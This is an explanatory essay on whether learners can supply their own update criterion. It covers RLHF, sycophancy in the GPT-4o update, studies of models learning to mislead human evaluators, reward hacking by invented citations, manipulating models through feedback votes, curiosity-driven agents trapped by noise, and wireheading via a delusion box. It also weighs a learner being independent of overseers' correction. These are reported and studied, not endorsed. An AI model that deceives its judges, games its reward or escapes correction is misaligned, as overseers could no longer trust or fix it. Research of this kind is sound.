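# Can a learner judge its own updates? Self-evaluation, novelty-driven learning and independence from overseers' rewards

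## What an update criterion is, and why one might take it away from the overseers

A learning system is a program that changes with experience. Its behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training repeatedly makes small changes to them to improve the system's score on some measure. In the large language models behind products such as ChatGPT, an important part of that measure comes from people. Raters compare the model's answers, a second model learns to imitate the raters' choices, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

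The *update criterion* is the quantity that determines which changes to make to the parameters, and how strongly. The *overseers* are the people or institution responsible for the training, along with the raters and scoring models that act for them. The learner might supply the criterion instead of the overseers, using its own sense of what is new to it or what fits what it already knows. One reason to want this is that human judgement costs money and becomes unreliable on tasks too hard for people to check. Another is distrust of the judges, since raters have biases, a learner can find ways to please them without doing the job, and whoever controls the judgements influences what the learner becomes. A criterion inside the learner might avoid these problems, depending on what it means to be "independent" of the overseers.

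### One step of learning

In reinforcement learning a system tries something, receives a number called the reward, and becomes more or less likely to do the same again. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the training of language models, gives the classic form of the step, which comes from an algorithm called REINFORCE. In modern notation it is

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(r - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

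Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $\Delta\theta$ for the change in them. The situation is $s$ (for a language model, the text so far), the action is $a$ (the next word or word fragment, called a token), and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability the system gave that action. The gradient term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the direction to move the parameters to make the action more probable. The reward is $r$, the baseline $b$ is a typical reward, such as the average over a batch of attempts, and $\alpha$ is a small positive number that sets the step size. The update makes the action more likely when the reward is above the baseline and less likely when it is below.

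Suppose, as an invented example, that a model has a single parameter, the log-odds of answering "Sydney" rather than "Canberra" when asked for the capital of Australia. It answers "Sydney" with probability 0.6, and does so this time, so the gradient term is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Let $\alpha$ be 1 and $b$ be 0.5. If a rater who shares the mistake gives a reward of 1, the parameter rises by 0.2 and the probability of "Sydney" rises to about 0.65. If a rater who knows the answer gives 0, the probability falls to about 0.55. If the model's own confidence, 0.6, replaces the rater's reward, the parameter rises by 0.04 and the probability of "Sydney" rises to about 0.61.

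The formula works the same way in all three cases because it doesn't depend on where $r$ came from. Lambert also gives a more general version, which replaces $r - b$ with a placeholder for any of several standard quantities, such as the total reward of an attempt or the amount by which an action beat the average. Every quantity he lists is based on some reward, but the derivation of the formula requires only a number for each thing tried. That number can come from a rater, a program that runs tests, or the learner itself. The learner can use its error in predicting what it would see next (the usual reward for artificial curiosity) or a grade that it gives its own answer. A reward computed from the learner's own predictions, knowledge or outputs, with no outside score, is an *intrinsic reward*.

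The baseline makes the updates less noisy without biasing them, so long as it doesn't depend on the action taken. Because the probabilities of all possible actions sum to one, its contribution to the average update is zero.

The one real difference between a rater's score and a learner's confidence in its own answer is that the learner's confidence depends on the parameters being updated. The textbook derivation treats the reward as fixed while the parameters vary, which is true only of the rater's score. A programmer can hold the learner's score constant within a step. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), a comparison of AI feedback with human feedback, uses a training procedure in which no gradient passes through the factor that corresponds to $r - b$. But across steps, a learner that scores itself uses the same parameters to produce its answers and the next round of scores, so an update that changes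 its answers can also change how it scores them.

Much learning happens without a score or a rater. In pretraining, the long first phase of a language model's training, the model predicts the next token in an enormous body of text, and each update raises the log-probability of the token that actually came next. In the formula, the text supplies the action, and the factor in front of the gradient is always one. Lambert illustrates the result by giving Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It continues with George W. Bush, then runs on into the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and some facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the later phases of training, gives the same name in two tidy sentences. On this question, at least, the base model could already produce the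 fact, and the later training changed how the answer was written.

### Scores from people

The best-known of those later phases is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert describes in three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between answers and use them to train a reward model, which scores outputs in place of a human. Finally, they run reinforcement learning on the language model with the reward model's score as the reward. They use a reward model because this last step needs far more scores than people could provide.

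Raters mostly compare, since choosing the better of two answers is easier than putting a number on one. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey, give the standard way to turn comparisons into scores, the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(y \text{ preferred to } y') = \sigma\big(R(y) - R(y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers the first is 50%. The chance rises to 73% if the first answer scores one point higher, and to 88% if it scores two points higher. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit raters' choices. The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so a score means nothing on its own. Raters would probably pick a high-scoring answer over others, though not necessarily because it is true.

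In the final step the score usually arrives once, when the answer is complete, and in the simpler algorithms every token of the answer then gets the same credit or blame. Developers often add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write down the policy at which such training would arrive if it worked perfectly:

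$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

For each question $x$, training multiplies the old probability of every possible answer $y$ by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward. $\beta$ sets how strongly the reward affects the probabilities. If the reward model overrates some trait, training raises the probability of answers that have it too much.

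On some tasks a program can replace the reward model, for instance by running unit tests on code or comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution. Liu and colleagues note that such checkers need a reference answer or a precise specification, and that many of them return a result only at the end of a long chain of reasoning. For advice, essays and most conversation there is nothing to check against, so developers rely on human preference.

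### What goes wrong with outside judges

The best-known example of rater bias is an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that OpenAI rolled out on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was markedly sycophantic and tended to endorse whatever the user said or felt, even against the facts or good sense. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive acts.

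OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The update combined several changes, each of which had looked good separately. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that the users' ratings, which sometimes favour agreeable answers, probably amplified the shift. Tests before the launch looked fine, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but no evaluation in the launch process measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

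This is a company's early assessment of its own mistake, and OpenAI reported no experiment that isolates the effect of the votes. It also mentioned that the model's memory of past conversations can make sycophancy worse in some cases. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from a few days earlier, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Whatever the exact cause, users' approval went into the reward, and users' approval in a trial then helped persuade the company to launch. The trial was unlikely to expose the bias in users' approval because it relied on the same kind of signal.

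Shapira and colleagues work out when a bias of this sort grows under training. Suppose that a user's message contains a false belief, and that the model, before RLHF, would endorse it with probability $p$. If the training pushes only gently, then

$$\text{change in } p \;\approx\; \beta\, p\,(1-p)\,\big(\bar r_{\text{agree}} - \bar r_{\text{correct}}\big)$$

where the two barred terms are the average rewards of answers that agree with the user and of answers that correct the user. The bias needs a reward gap in favour of agreement, and it also needs a model in two minds. With $p$ at one half, the product $p(1-p)$ is 0.25. With $p$ at 0.02 it is about 0.02, and the same gap moves the model less than a tenth as far. A model that is firm about the facts gives a biased judge little to work on, which is a modest point in favour of relying on what the learner knows.

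To see how common such gaps are, the same team added a user's mistake to factual questions, generated 64 answers to each that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. When the team then drew several answers from a model and kept the one with the highest score, agreement with the user went up on those prompts and down on the others. These reward models therefore pushed toward the truth on most prompts, and the fault is limited to particular questions, though there are many of them.

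The usual quality check, which is whether raters agree with one another, might not catch this. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) suggests that raters who work under the same conditions may lean the same way because of those conditions, in which case their agreement is not evidence of accuracy.

Bias needs no effort from the learner, but reward hacking involves the learner behaving in a way that gets a high reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) gives an example. A rater likes an answer that looks well sourced, while the developers want one that is well sourced. Telling the difference requires looking up the references, which takes time, so a model that invents plausible references can still get the reward. In *wireheading*, a more drastic kind of reward hacking, the learner takes control of the measurement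 or the reward signal itself, as a cleaning robot would if it taped over its dirt sensor. Inventing references is not wireheading, because the model misleads the rater without tampering with the measurement process.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the most often cited experiment on the gaming of human judges. In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote short programs. The models had about seven billion parameters each, which was small for the time. For the reading task, the team tried two reward models, a specialised one that imitated human judgements of such arguments and a general one built from votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare chatbots. For programming, there were too few human judgements to train on,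 so the team rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests, having found this to be a fair stand-in for how its evaluators worked.

Then 35 freelancers and 10 students judged the outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for a reading question and ten for a program, and earned more for correct verdicts. Correctness barely improved in any of the setups. These are the other results:

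| Setup | Rise in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specialised reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, the reading model invented more convincing evidence and argued more coherently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote tangled code that passed the few tests evaluators wrote themselves but failed the full set. As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. Those models got better at the tasks and misled people much less.

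The result looks less solid now than it did in 2024. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) found in the code that the reward models for the reading task never received the passage, so they could score how plausible an argument sounded but could not check it against the text. The language model received only the opening of each passage, which in about 86 to 88% of cases did not contain enough to work out the answer. When the researchers reran the original setup, the model learned to give the same letter nearly every time and to defend it with made-up quotations. They then switched to a newer model, asked it to reason before answering, and gave the full text to both the language model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward hacking disappeared.

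This check also has gaps, since it covers only one of the three setups and nobody repeated the part with human evaluators. When Chandna and colleagues restored the missing-text problem but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, yet the reward hacking did not return, which fits poorly with their statement that the missing text explains all of it. They don't dispute that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and they point out that this has happened in real products through user feedback. Together, the two studies support a fairly narrow conclusion. Training rewards persuasion when the judge can't see the evidence and the learner can't find the answer, but even a reward model built from casual votes can teach accuracy when both can find the truth.

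The narrow version is still reason to look for alternatives, because researchers hope to train systems on problems that people cannot check. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) cites Wen and colleagues in explaining why researchers want methods that use no human labels. The paper tests a range of such methods under harder conditions than usual and finds none reliable.

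The remaining complaint is that someone may deliberately steer the learner through its judges. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that one ordinary user, using only prompts and the voting buttons, could change a model that learns from such votes for everyone who uses it. The effects included false claims that the model absorbed as knowledge, a tendency towards insecure code, and fake financial news. The organisation that runs the training doesn't need to influence the model covertly, as an outsider does, because it has the authority to choose the signals and set their weights, so a criterion that comes from overseers is only as trustworthy as they are.

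### Four senses of independence

"Independent of the overseers" can mean several things. Four of these meanings are worth distinguishing, because people who argue for self-evaluating learners tend to switch between them.

- *Run-time independence*: no overseer's score enters the update while the system learns. Pretraining has it, because the next token of the text settles each update.
- *Independence of origin*: the criterion does not derive from overseers' choices, data or earlier training. An animal's taste for sugar has it, since natural selection produced that taste and no trainer picked it.
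- *Independence from the learner*: the learner can raise the criterion's reading only by doing what it is meant to measure. A chess program has it if its reward is the result of games under rules that it cannot break, because then it has to win.
- *Independence from correction*: overseers cannot change or overrule the criterion once learning has begun. A learning space probe that has lost radio contact has it, whether or not anyone wanted that.

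A system can have one of these and lack the others. Pretraining runs without a rater, but people wrote the text, and the developers who selected it can stop the run or change the data at any time. The chess program also needs no rater and can't cheat, but someone decided that it should play to win and can switch it to another game. The Sydney model that takes its own confidence as its reward has run-time independence but very little else, because its confidence came from earlier training and it can raise its reward by becoming surer of a wrong answer.

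Addressing the different complaints about outside judges also requires different kinds of independence. Taking the raters out of the loop closes the channel that Hillel and colleagues used and stops new bias from coming in. It doesn't remove bias that the learner picked up earlier from human text or human ratings, which only independence of origin would remove. Independence from the learner would help against gaming, since a learner that can fool a rater may find its own grader even easier to satisfy. Some designs pursue this by putting the criterion where the learner cannot reach it, while leaving the overseers in charge.

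Independence from correction is the hardest of the four to want without reservation. It would block a manipulator who arrived after training had begun, but also people trying to repair a mistake. In April 2025, the faulty signal came from outside the model, but so did the expert testers' doubts and the decision to restore the earlier version.

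## Agents rewarded for surprise, and the television they cannot stop watching

In 1991, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that a learner could get its reward from its own failed predictions. The learners in this research are agents, programs that act in an environment such as a maze or a video game. The reward, usually called curiosity, is high when the environment does something the agent did not expect. Nobody has to score the agent's behavior, so curiosity is a good first test of whether a learner's own knowledge can supply the criterion for its updates.

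### Surprise and learning progress

A curious agent has two parts that learn. The *world model* predicts what the agent will observe after each action, and the *policy* chooses the actions. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, trace most later designs back to two rewards that Schmidhuber published that year. One pays the policy the size of the world model's mistake:

$$r_t = e_t(s_t,a_t) = \lVert \hat s_{t+1} - s_{t+1} \rVert$$

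$s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action, $s_{t+1}$ is what the agent observes next and $\hat s_{t+1}$ is what the world model predicted. The bars denote the distance between the observation and the prediction. The subscript on $e_t$ marks the version of the world model that made the prediction, since the model changes with every update.

The world model learns to reduce its prediction error, while the policy learns to seek out places where that error is large. This works well in a predictable world, because the world model learns to predict each place the agent visits, the reward there shrinks, and the agent moves on.

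The trouble is that some errors never shrink. If we measure the mistake as surprise, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened, the average surprise splits exactly into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log q(s_{t+1})\big] = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$$

If the true probabilities are $p$ and the model's are $q$, the model's average surprise is the sum of two terms. The entropy $H(p)$ is the surprise that remains for someone who knows the true odds, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence is the extra surprise that comes from having the odds wrong. Learning can remove only the extra surprise. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues, 2023) points out that after unlimited experience the reward therefore settles at the entropy instead of at zero, and an agent may stay forever wherever the entropy is highest. Theorists have defined an ideal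 knowledge-seeking agent that pursues only what it can still learn, but a real agent observes only the total surprise.

An agent rewarded for surprise can get stuck watching a television that shows white noise, because every frame is new and unpredictable. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) credits this standard example to Schmidhuber.

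Suppose an agent can either look at a screen or explore a room at each step. The screen shows one of eight equally likely pictures. The agent already knows the odds, so every look will always yield $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits of surprise (one bit is the surprise of a fair coin toss). The room yields 5 bits on the first visit and half as much on each visit after that.

| Visit | Surprise in the room | Fall in the room's surprise due to the visit | Surprise at the screen | Fall in the screen's surprise |
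|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 bits | 2.5 bits | 3 bits | 0 |
| 2 | 2.5 bits | 1.25 bits | 3 bits | 0 |
| 3 | 1.25 bits | 0.625 bits | 3 bits | 0 |
| 4 | 0.625 bits | 0.3125 bits | 3 bits | 0 |

An agent that always picks the larger surprise visits the room once, for 5 bits. A second visit would yield only 2.5 bits and the screen yields 3, so the agent never goes back. Over ten steps it collects 5 + 9 × 3 = 32 bits, while an agent that stayed in the room would collect just under 10. The screen-watcher does very well by its own criterion, but it could still remove half of the room's surprise by learning.

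Schmidhuber's other 1991 reward pays for the drop in error instead of the error:

$$r_t = e_t(s_t,a_t) - e_{t+1}(s_t,a_t)$$

Both terms refer to the same observation, before and after the world model has updated on it. This is the simplest measure of learning progress. In the example, the agent now gets 2.5 bits from its first visit to the room, then 1.25 and so on, and nothing from the screen. It stays in the room until there is almost nothing left to learn. (Language models that set their own tasks can use a relative of this reward, which favours tasks they can neither always solve nor never solve.)

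But the table uses averages, which the agent can't see. The agent sees one picture, updates, and compares its errors on that picture before and after. If the picture is a boat, the update moves the prediction towards the boat, so the error on the boat falls. The agent then gets a reward for progress, although it is no better at predicting the next picture.

Other measures of learning have a similar weakness. *Adapting Behavior via Intrinsic Reward* (Linke, Ady and colleagues, 2019) compared 14 intrinsic rewards on a simple task in which each action produced a sample of a different number, and a separate small learner estimated each number. A learner's update was $w \leftarrow w + \alpha\delta$, where $w$ is the estimate, $\delta$ is the gap between the latest sample and the estimate, and $\alpha$ is the step size. With noisy samples, $\delta$ never settles at zero, so the estimate keeps changing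 and continues to generate reward if change is rewarded. Linke's team found that rewards for the amount of learning worked well when each learner lowered its own step size once it stopped improving. This solution moves part of the judgement about what is learnable into the learning rule, so it depends on that rule being accurate.

### Predicting only what matters to the agent

In 2017 Pathak's team saw no computationally feasible way to measure learning progress, so they went back to prediction error and changed what the agent had to predict. Their example was an agent watching leaves in a breeze. It could never predict the position of every leaf, so its error would stay high even though the leaves don't affect it. They wanted the agent to predict only what it controls and what affects it, such as a vehicle driven by someone else.

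They had no list of such things, so they trained a network to find them. The network looks at the situations before and after an action and guesses which action the agent took. To do this it converts each image $s$ into a shorter list of numbers $\phi(s)$, called features, and since leaves are no help in guessing the action, training gives the features no reason to describe leaves. This is an *inverse dynamics* model, because it works backwards from the result to the action. The reward is the error in predicting the features:

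$$r_t = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\big\lVert \hat\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \big\rVert^2$$

where $\eta$ sets the scale. With this reward alone, and nothing from the game, an agent crossed a good part of the first level of Super Mario Bros., and what it had learned there helped it explore later levels faster. Pathak's team concluded that the agent would get no reward for reaching states that are inherently unpredictable. That holds for the leaves, which move whatever the agent does.

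### Fifty-four environments without a score

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards, Pathak and colleagues, 2018) tested how far agents could get with curiosity as their only reward. The 54 test environments were 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two simulated physical tasks (an ant-like robot and a juggling paddle), two-player Pong and two three-dimensional mazes. The researchers used game scores only to measure the results and never gave them to the agents.

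They tried four ways of describing the screen to the world model. Raw pixels worked badly everywhere, probably because small irrelevant details dominated the error. Features from a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images, did reasonably well but were unstable. The other two were Pathak's inverse dynamics features and the output of a network with fixed random weights. Agents with inverse dynamics features outscored an agent acting at random in 75% of the Atari games, and agents with random features did so in 70%.

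Those percentages compare the agents with random play, which is a low bar, but some of the behaviour was impressive. In Breakout, where a ball knocks out bricks, the pattern of remaining bricks grows more complicated the longer the player survives, so an agent looking for surprise also collected points. A Mario agent trained on 2,048 copies of the game at once discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. When curious agents controlled both paddles in Pong, their rallies grew so long that the emulator reached a limit and started cycling through background colours. In a few games, curious agents did worse than random play, either because the score had little to do with exploring or because the agent explored badly.

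The team then built the thought experiment. They placed an agent in a nine-room maze, in the room furthest from the goal, and gave it a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. Agents with only this reward did not find the goal in any trial. Agents that also had a curiosity reward usually learned to reach it every time. Next, the team put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. Learning became drastically slower, but the agents sometimes learned to reach the goal consistently if the experiment ran long enough.

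So the television was a strong distraction but not always a permanent trap. However, these agents also received a reward for reaching the goal, so after stumbling on it once, they had a reason other than curiosity to return. An agent rewarded only for surprise, like the one in the worked example, has no such reason, and the experiment gives little reason to expect that it would stop watching.

### Noise behind a button

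Unlike the leaves, the television in the maze is under the agent's control, because the agent has the remote. Pathak's features are meant to capture what depends on the agent's actions, so they don't filter out a random channel that the agent selects. The inverse dynamics network has to infer which action the agent took, and if the picture has changed, the agent probably pressed the button. To detect that change, the features have to include some information about what was on the screen before and after. The world model then has to predict the next picture, which it can't do because the channel is random.

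Burda and colleagues concluded that, in general, an agent that generates the randomness itself can collect reward without making progress. In terms of the four senses of independence, the criterion is not independent of the learner. Pressing the button is therefore reward hacking, but it is not wireheading, because the prediction errors are real.

Two months after that study, some of the same researchers published a way to avoid predicting what happens next altogether. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) they listed four reasons for a prediction error to be high: the agent has seen few similar examples, the outcome is random, the model lacks information or capacity, or the training has failed to find a good solution. Only the lack of examples is a sign of novelty. To get rid of randomness as a cause, they set the agent a question with a fixed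 answer. A target network with random, frozen weights turns each observation $x$ into a list of numbers $f(x)$, and a predictor network $\hat f$ learns to reproduce them:

$$r_t = \lVert \hat f(x_{t+1}) - f(x_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

The numbers being predicted are arbitrary, but the predictor becomes accurate only on observations like those it has already seen, so its error is a rough measure of how unfamiliar an observation is. One agent rewarded for this error, and not for the game score, found 21 of the 24 rooms on the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game known for rarely giving points.

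This repair works in the worked example. The screen has only eight pictures, so the predictor soon learns the right answer for each, and the reward for looking fades even though the order stays random. If the screen shows a new picture every time, the reward continues. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* by adding an action to Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders that replaced the next frame with a photograph from a large collection. Both the random-network reward and the inverse dynamics features were vulnerable to it. Jarrett's team got a similar result in a maze where doing nothing brought up a layer of random pixels.

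How fast the reward fades is also hard to predict. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) points out that it depends on how the network happens to learn, while a simple count of visits would have a clear meaning.

An agent can get stuck this way even in a game with no television added. Burda's team had seen no such trap in their games, but Mavor-Parker and colleagues found one in videos of an earlier curiosity-driven agent playing Bank Heist. The player drives a getaway car through a maze, and each time the car leaves and returns, the banks reappear in random places. The agent kept driving in and out, dropping dynamite as it went, because it could predict neither the banks' locations nor the explosions. Its score was high because banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car. The researchers found that the car's coverage of the maze fell sharply as the score rose.

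This is a problem for the whole literature, which often uses game score as a proxy for exploration. Jarrett's team later tested a different curious agent on the same game and found the opposite pattern: the trapped agent scored badly and the repaired one scored far better. A trapped agent can evidently score high or low, so a high score is weak evidence that curiosity led the agent to learn anything.

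### Taking the noise out of the reward

Later repairs try to estimate how much of an error is noise and to pay only for the rest. Mavor-Parker and colleagues trained the world model to make two predictions, the next observation and how far off that prediction is likely to be. The reward subtracts one from the other:

$$r_t = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{j=1}^{D}\Big[(s_{t+1,j}-\hat s_{t+1,j})^2 - \eta\,\hat\sigma^2_{t+1,j}\Big]$$

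where $j$ runs over the $D$ numbers that make up an observation, $\hat\sigma^2$ is the predicted size of the noise, and $\eta$ sets how much of it to subtract. They checked the idea on pairs of handwritten digits. A 0 was always followed by the same 0, and a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9, which makes eight possibilities, as on the screen in the example. An ordinary network kept producing a much larger reward for the random pairs. With the noise subtracted, the two kinds of pair ended up equally rewarding. Agents with this reward also kept exploring in mazes and games where a button produced noise.

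Mavor-Parker's team acknowledge that the network is not guaranteed to separate noise from ignorance cleanly, and that its estimates of noise are least reliable in unfamiliar territory, which a curious agent is meant to explore. The researchers also had to choose $\eta$ and used different values for different experiments.

Jarrett's team avoid estimating the amount of noise. Their illustration is a bet on a hidden die. You bet on six and lose. You couldn't have predicted the loss, but afterwards you can infer that the die showed something from one to five, and given that fact the loss makes complete sense. So you understand the game and have no reason to keep betting in order to learn it. In their method one network looks at what happened and writes a hindsight summary $z_{t+1}$ of whatever was unpredictable about it. Another network, $f$, tries to reconstruct the outcome with the summary's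 help:

$$r_t = \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\big\lVert s_{t+1} - f(s_t,a_t,z_{t+1})\big\rVert^2 + \log\frac{p(z_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}{p(z_{t+1})}$$

The squared term is the error that remains even with hindsight. If training used only this term, a summary that copied the outcome would bring the error to zero and leave nothing to explore. The logarithm prevents this. It is large when the summary can be predicted from the situation and action, so training keeps predictable information out of the summary. The setting $\lambda$ balances the two terms.

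Jarrett and colleagues prove that this reward falls to zero once the networks have learned everything, provided they can represent the truth. In the maze with noise on demand, an existing curious agent called BYOL-Explore went straight to the noise-making action and repeated it endlessly, while the version with hindsight explored as well as it did without noise. The hindsight version also found most of the rooms in Montezuma's Revenge when the game did not reliably carry out the agent's moves, whereas BYOL-Explore made no progress there on curiosity alone. These results come from three runs each, and a wider test on ten hard games had only one run per game.

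Bhaskara and Wang return to learning progress and try to measure it properly. Ideally, they argue, an agent should get credit for every improvement in its predictions of everything it has seen so far. Recomputing that at each step would be far too slow. But when they add the improvements up over a whole run, nearly all the terms cancel, and each observation contributes its error at the time of the visit minus its error at the end of training. The agent can't know the final error in advance, so a small extra network, the critic $c$, learns to estimate it:

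$$r_t = e_t(s_t,a_t) - c(s_t,a_t)$$

In the example, the critic would learn that surprise stays at 3 bits for the screen and falls to zero for the room. The rewards would then be 3 − 3 = 0 for the screen and 5, then 2.5, then 1.25 for the room.

Their test is a grid of 30 by 30 cells, each showing a pattern of 200 black or white pixels. Each cell in the left half has a fixed pattern, while each cell in the right half shows a new random pattern on every visit. The agent starts at the border, on the noisy side, and takes 35,000 steps. The table gives the world model's final error on the learnable half, averaged over five runs, and the share of the last 5,000 steps the agent spent there.

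| Reward | Final error | Time in the learnable half |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.114 | about 0% |
| Random network, shown the pixels | 6.842 | 1.3% |
| Rarely visited cells | 5.588 | 58.7% |
| One-step learning progress | 2.939 | 32.2% |
| None (random moves) | 2.348 | 42.6% |
| Random network, shown the agent's position | 2.220 | 52.8% |
| Error minus the critic's estimate | 1.858 | 70.9% |
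| Error minus the true noise level | 1.736 | 95.3% |

The agent rewarded for prediction error learned about as little about the learnable half as an untrained agent. Rewarding one-step learning progress, which should solve the problem in theory, did worse than moving at random. Bhaskara and Wang attribute this to the fault in the boat example, where a single update can produce a large apparent improvement on any cell, noisy or not. The critic, which averages over many visits and over similar cells, did nearly as well as an agent that knows the true noise level.

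The demonstration is clean, but the world is very small, and Bhaskara and Wang have not yet tried the method on games or robots. Random moves do well partly because the grid has no walls, so an aimless agent drifts into the learnable half. Time spent in that half also only partly explains how much an agent learns. The agent that sought rarely visited cells spent more of its final steps there than the random one but learned much less. With a simpler critic, which kept a separate estimate for each cell, the agent reached an error of 1.912 while spending only 32.0% of its time there. Something else must matter too, perhaps the order of the visits.

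The critic can also misjudge the noise at a cell. If it underestimates the noise, the reward stays high, the agent returns, and the new visits correct the estimate. An overestimate is harder to correct because the reward drops to zero and the agent has less reason to go back. In the experiment the agent made a random move 30% of the time, which would have limited this problem. The final error also includes whatever the network is too small to learn. Bhaskara and Wang see that as an efficient use of limited capacity, but it means the agent treats a subject beyond its ability the same way it treats noise.

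### What the designer still decides

An agent rewarded only for curiosity has run-time independence but not independence of origin, because people chose to reward surprise and made many smaller choices that determine what counts as surprising. For example, the two random-network rows in the grid experiment differ only in whether the network sees the pixels or the agent's position, and the final error is 6.842 in one case and 2.220 in the other.

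A learning program normally receives a signal when the player dies in a game. Burda's large-scale study removed that signal because it can reveal the task. In Breakout, an agent that gets one point for every moment it stays alive will achieve a high score without knowing the rules. Without the signal, death only returned the agents to the start of the game, but they still mostly avoided it because the start was familiar and held few surprises. In the random-network work on Montezuma's Revenge, agents explored more when the curiosity reward continued past the end of a game.

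The large-scale study suggests that curiosity did well in games because designers arrange them to lead players from one new thing to the next. If so, the levels already provided much of the guidance that a score would have given. An agent that follows novelty through such a game has not found good behaviour on its own, and the same reward might produce nothing useful in an environment that nobody arranged.

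A more basic choice is what is worth knowing. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, define the value of information as the extra reward an agent can expect to earn because of what it has learned. By that definition a noisy television gives plenty of surprise and no valuable information. The opposite reward, for accurate prediction, fails in its own way, because an agent can satisfy it by staring at a blank wall. Their remedy is to pay the agent for changes in a quantity $\Phi$ that depends on its whole history $h_t$, such as the number of different places it has seen:

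$$F(h_t) = \gamma\,\Phi(h_t) - \Phi(h_{t-1})$$

where $\gamma$, slightly below one, discounts later rewards. When the payments are added up with that discount, each $\Phi$ cancels against the next, and if $\Phi$ has an upper limit the total over an endless run is the same whatever the agent does. Lidayan and colleagues prove that if $\Phi$ also never falls, the agent can't settle on behaviour that collects the bonus at the expense of the real reward. But their definition and their proof both need a real reward, and somebody outside the agent has to supply it. Without one there is no fact about which information is valuable, and the bonus by itself gives the agent no lasting reason to do one thing over another.

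Developers can stop or alter any of these agents during training, so none of them is independent of correction, and none of the experiments tried to make them so. An agent trained without raters can still be manipulated, because whoever controls what it can observe also controls what is new to it. Burda's team held their agents back for a long time by adding a television to the maze, without changing the reward.

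## An ideal knowledge-seeker offered control of its own senses

The agents in the maze could change the channel on the television but not choose what it showed. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) asked what agents would do with a *delusion box*, a device that let them rewrite their own observations. They argued that agents built to seek rewards, goals or correct predictions would use the box to deceive themselves, and that an agent built to seek knowledge would not. If they are right, a learner can't satisfy the criterion of knowledge by cheating, so that criterion is independent of the learner in a way that the reward for surprise was not.

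The box sits between the world and the agent's senses. At each step the agent sends an action to the world and a small program $d$ to the box. The world produces an observation $o^e$, and the agent receives $o = d(o^e)$. At the start $d$ passes everything through unchanged, and the agent has to discover from experience that it can change this. Ring and Orseau meant the box to stand for the many ways a capable machine might interfere with its own inputs, such as reprogramming the hardware that issues its rewards.

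The word "wireheading" comes from a 1954 experiment in which rats pressed a bar to send current into the reward centres of their own brains. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) calls the delusion box a precise analogue of that experiment for an agent with a reward signal, and a natural extension of wireheading to agents without one.

### Four agents and the box

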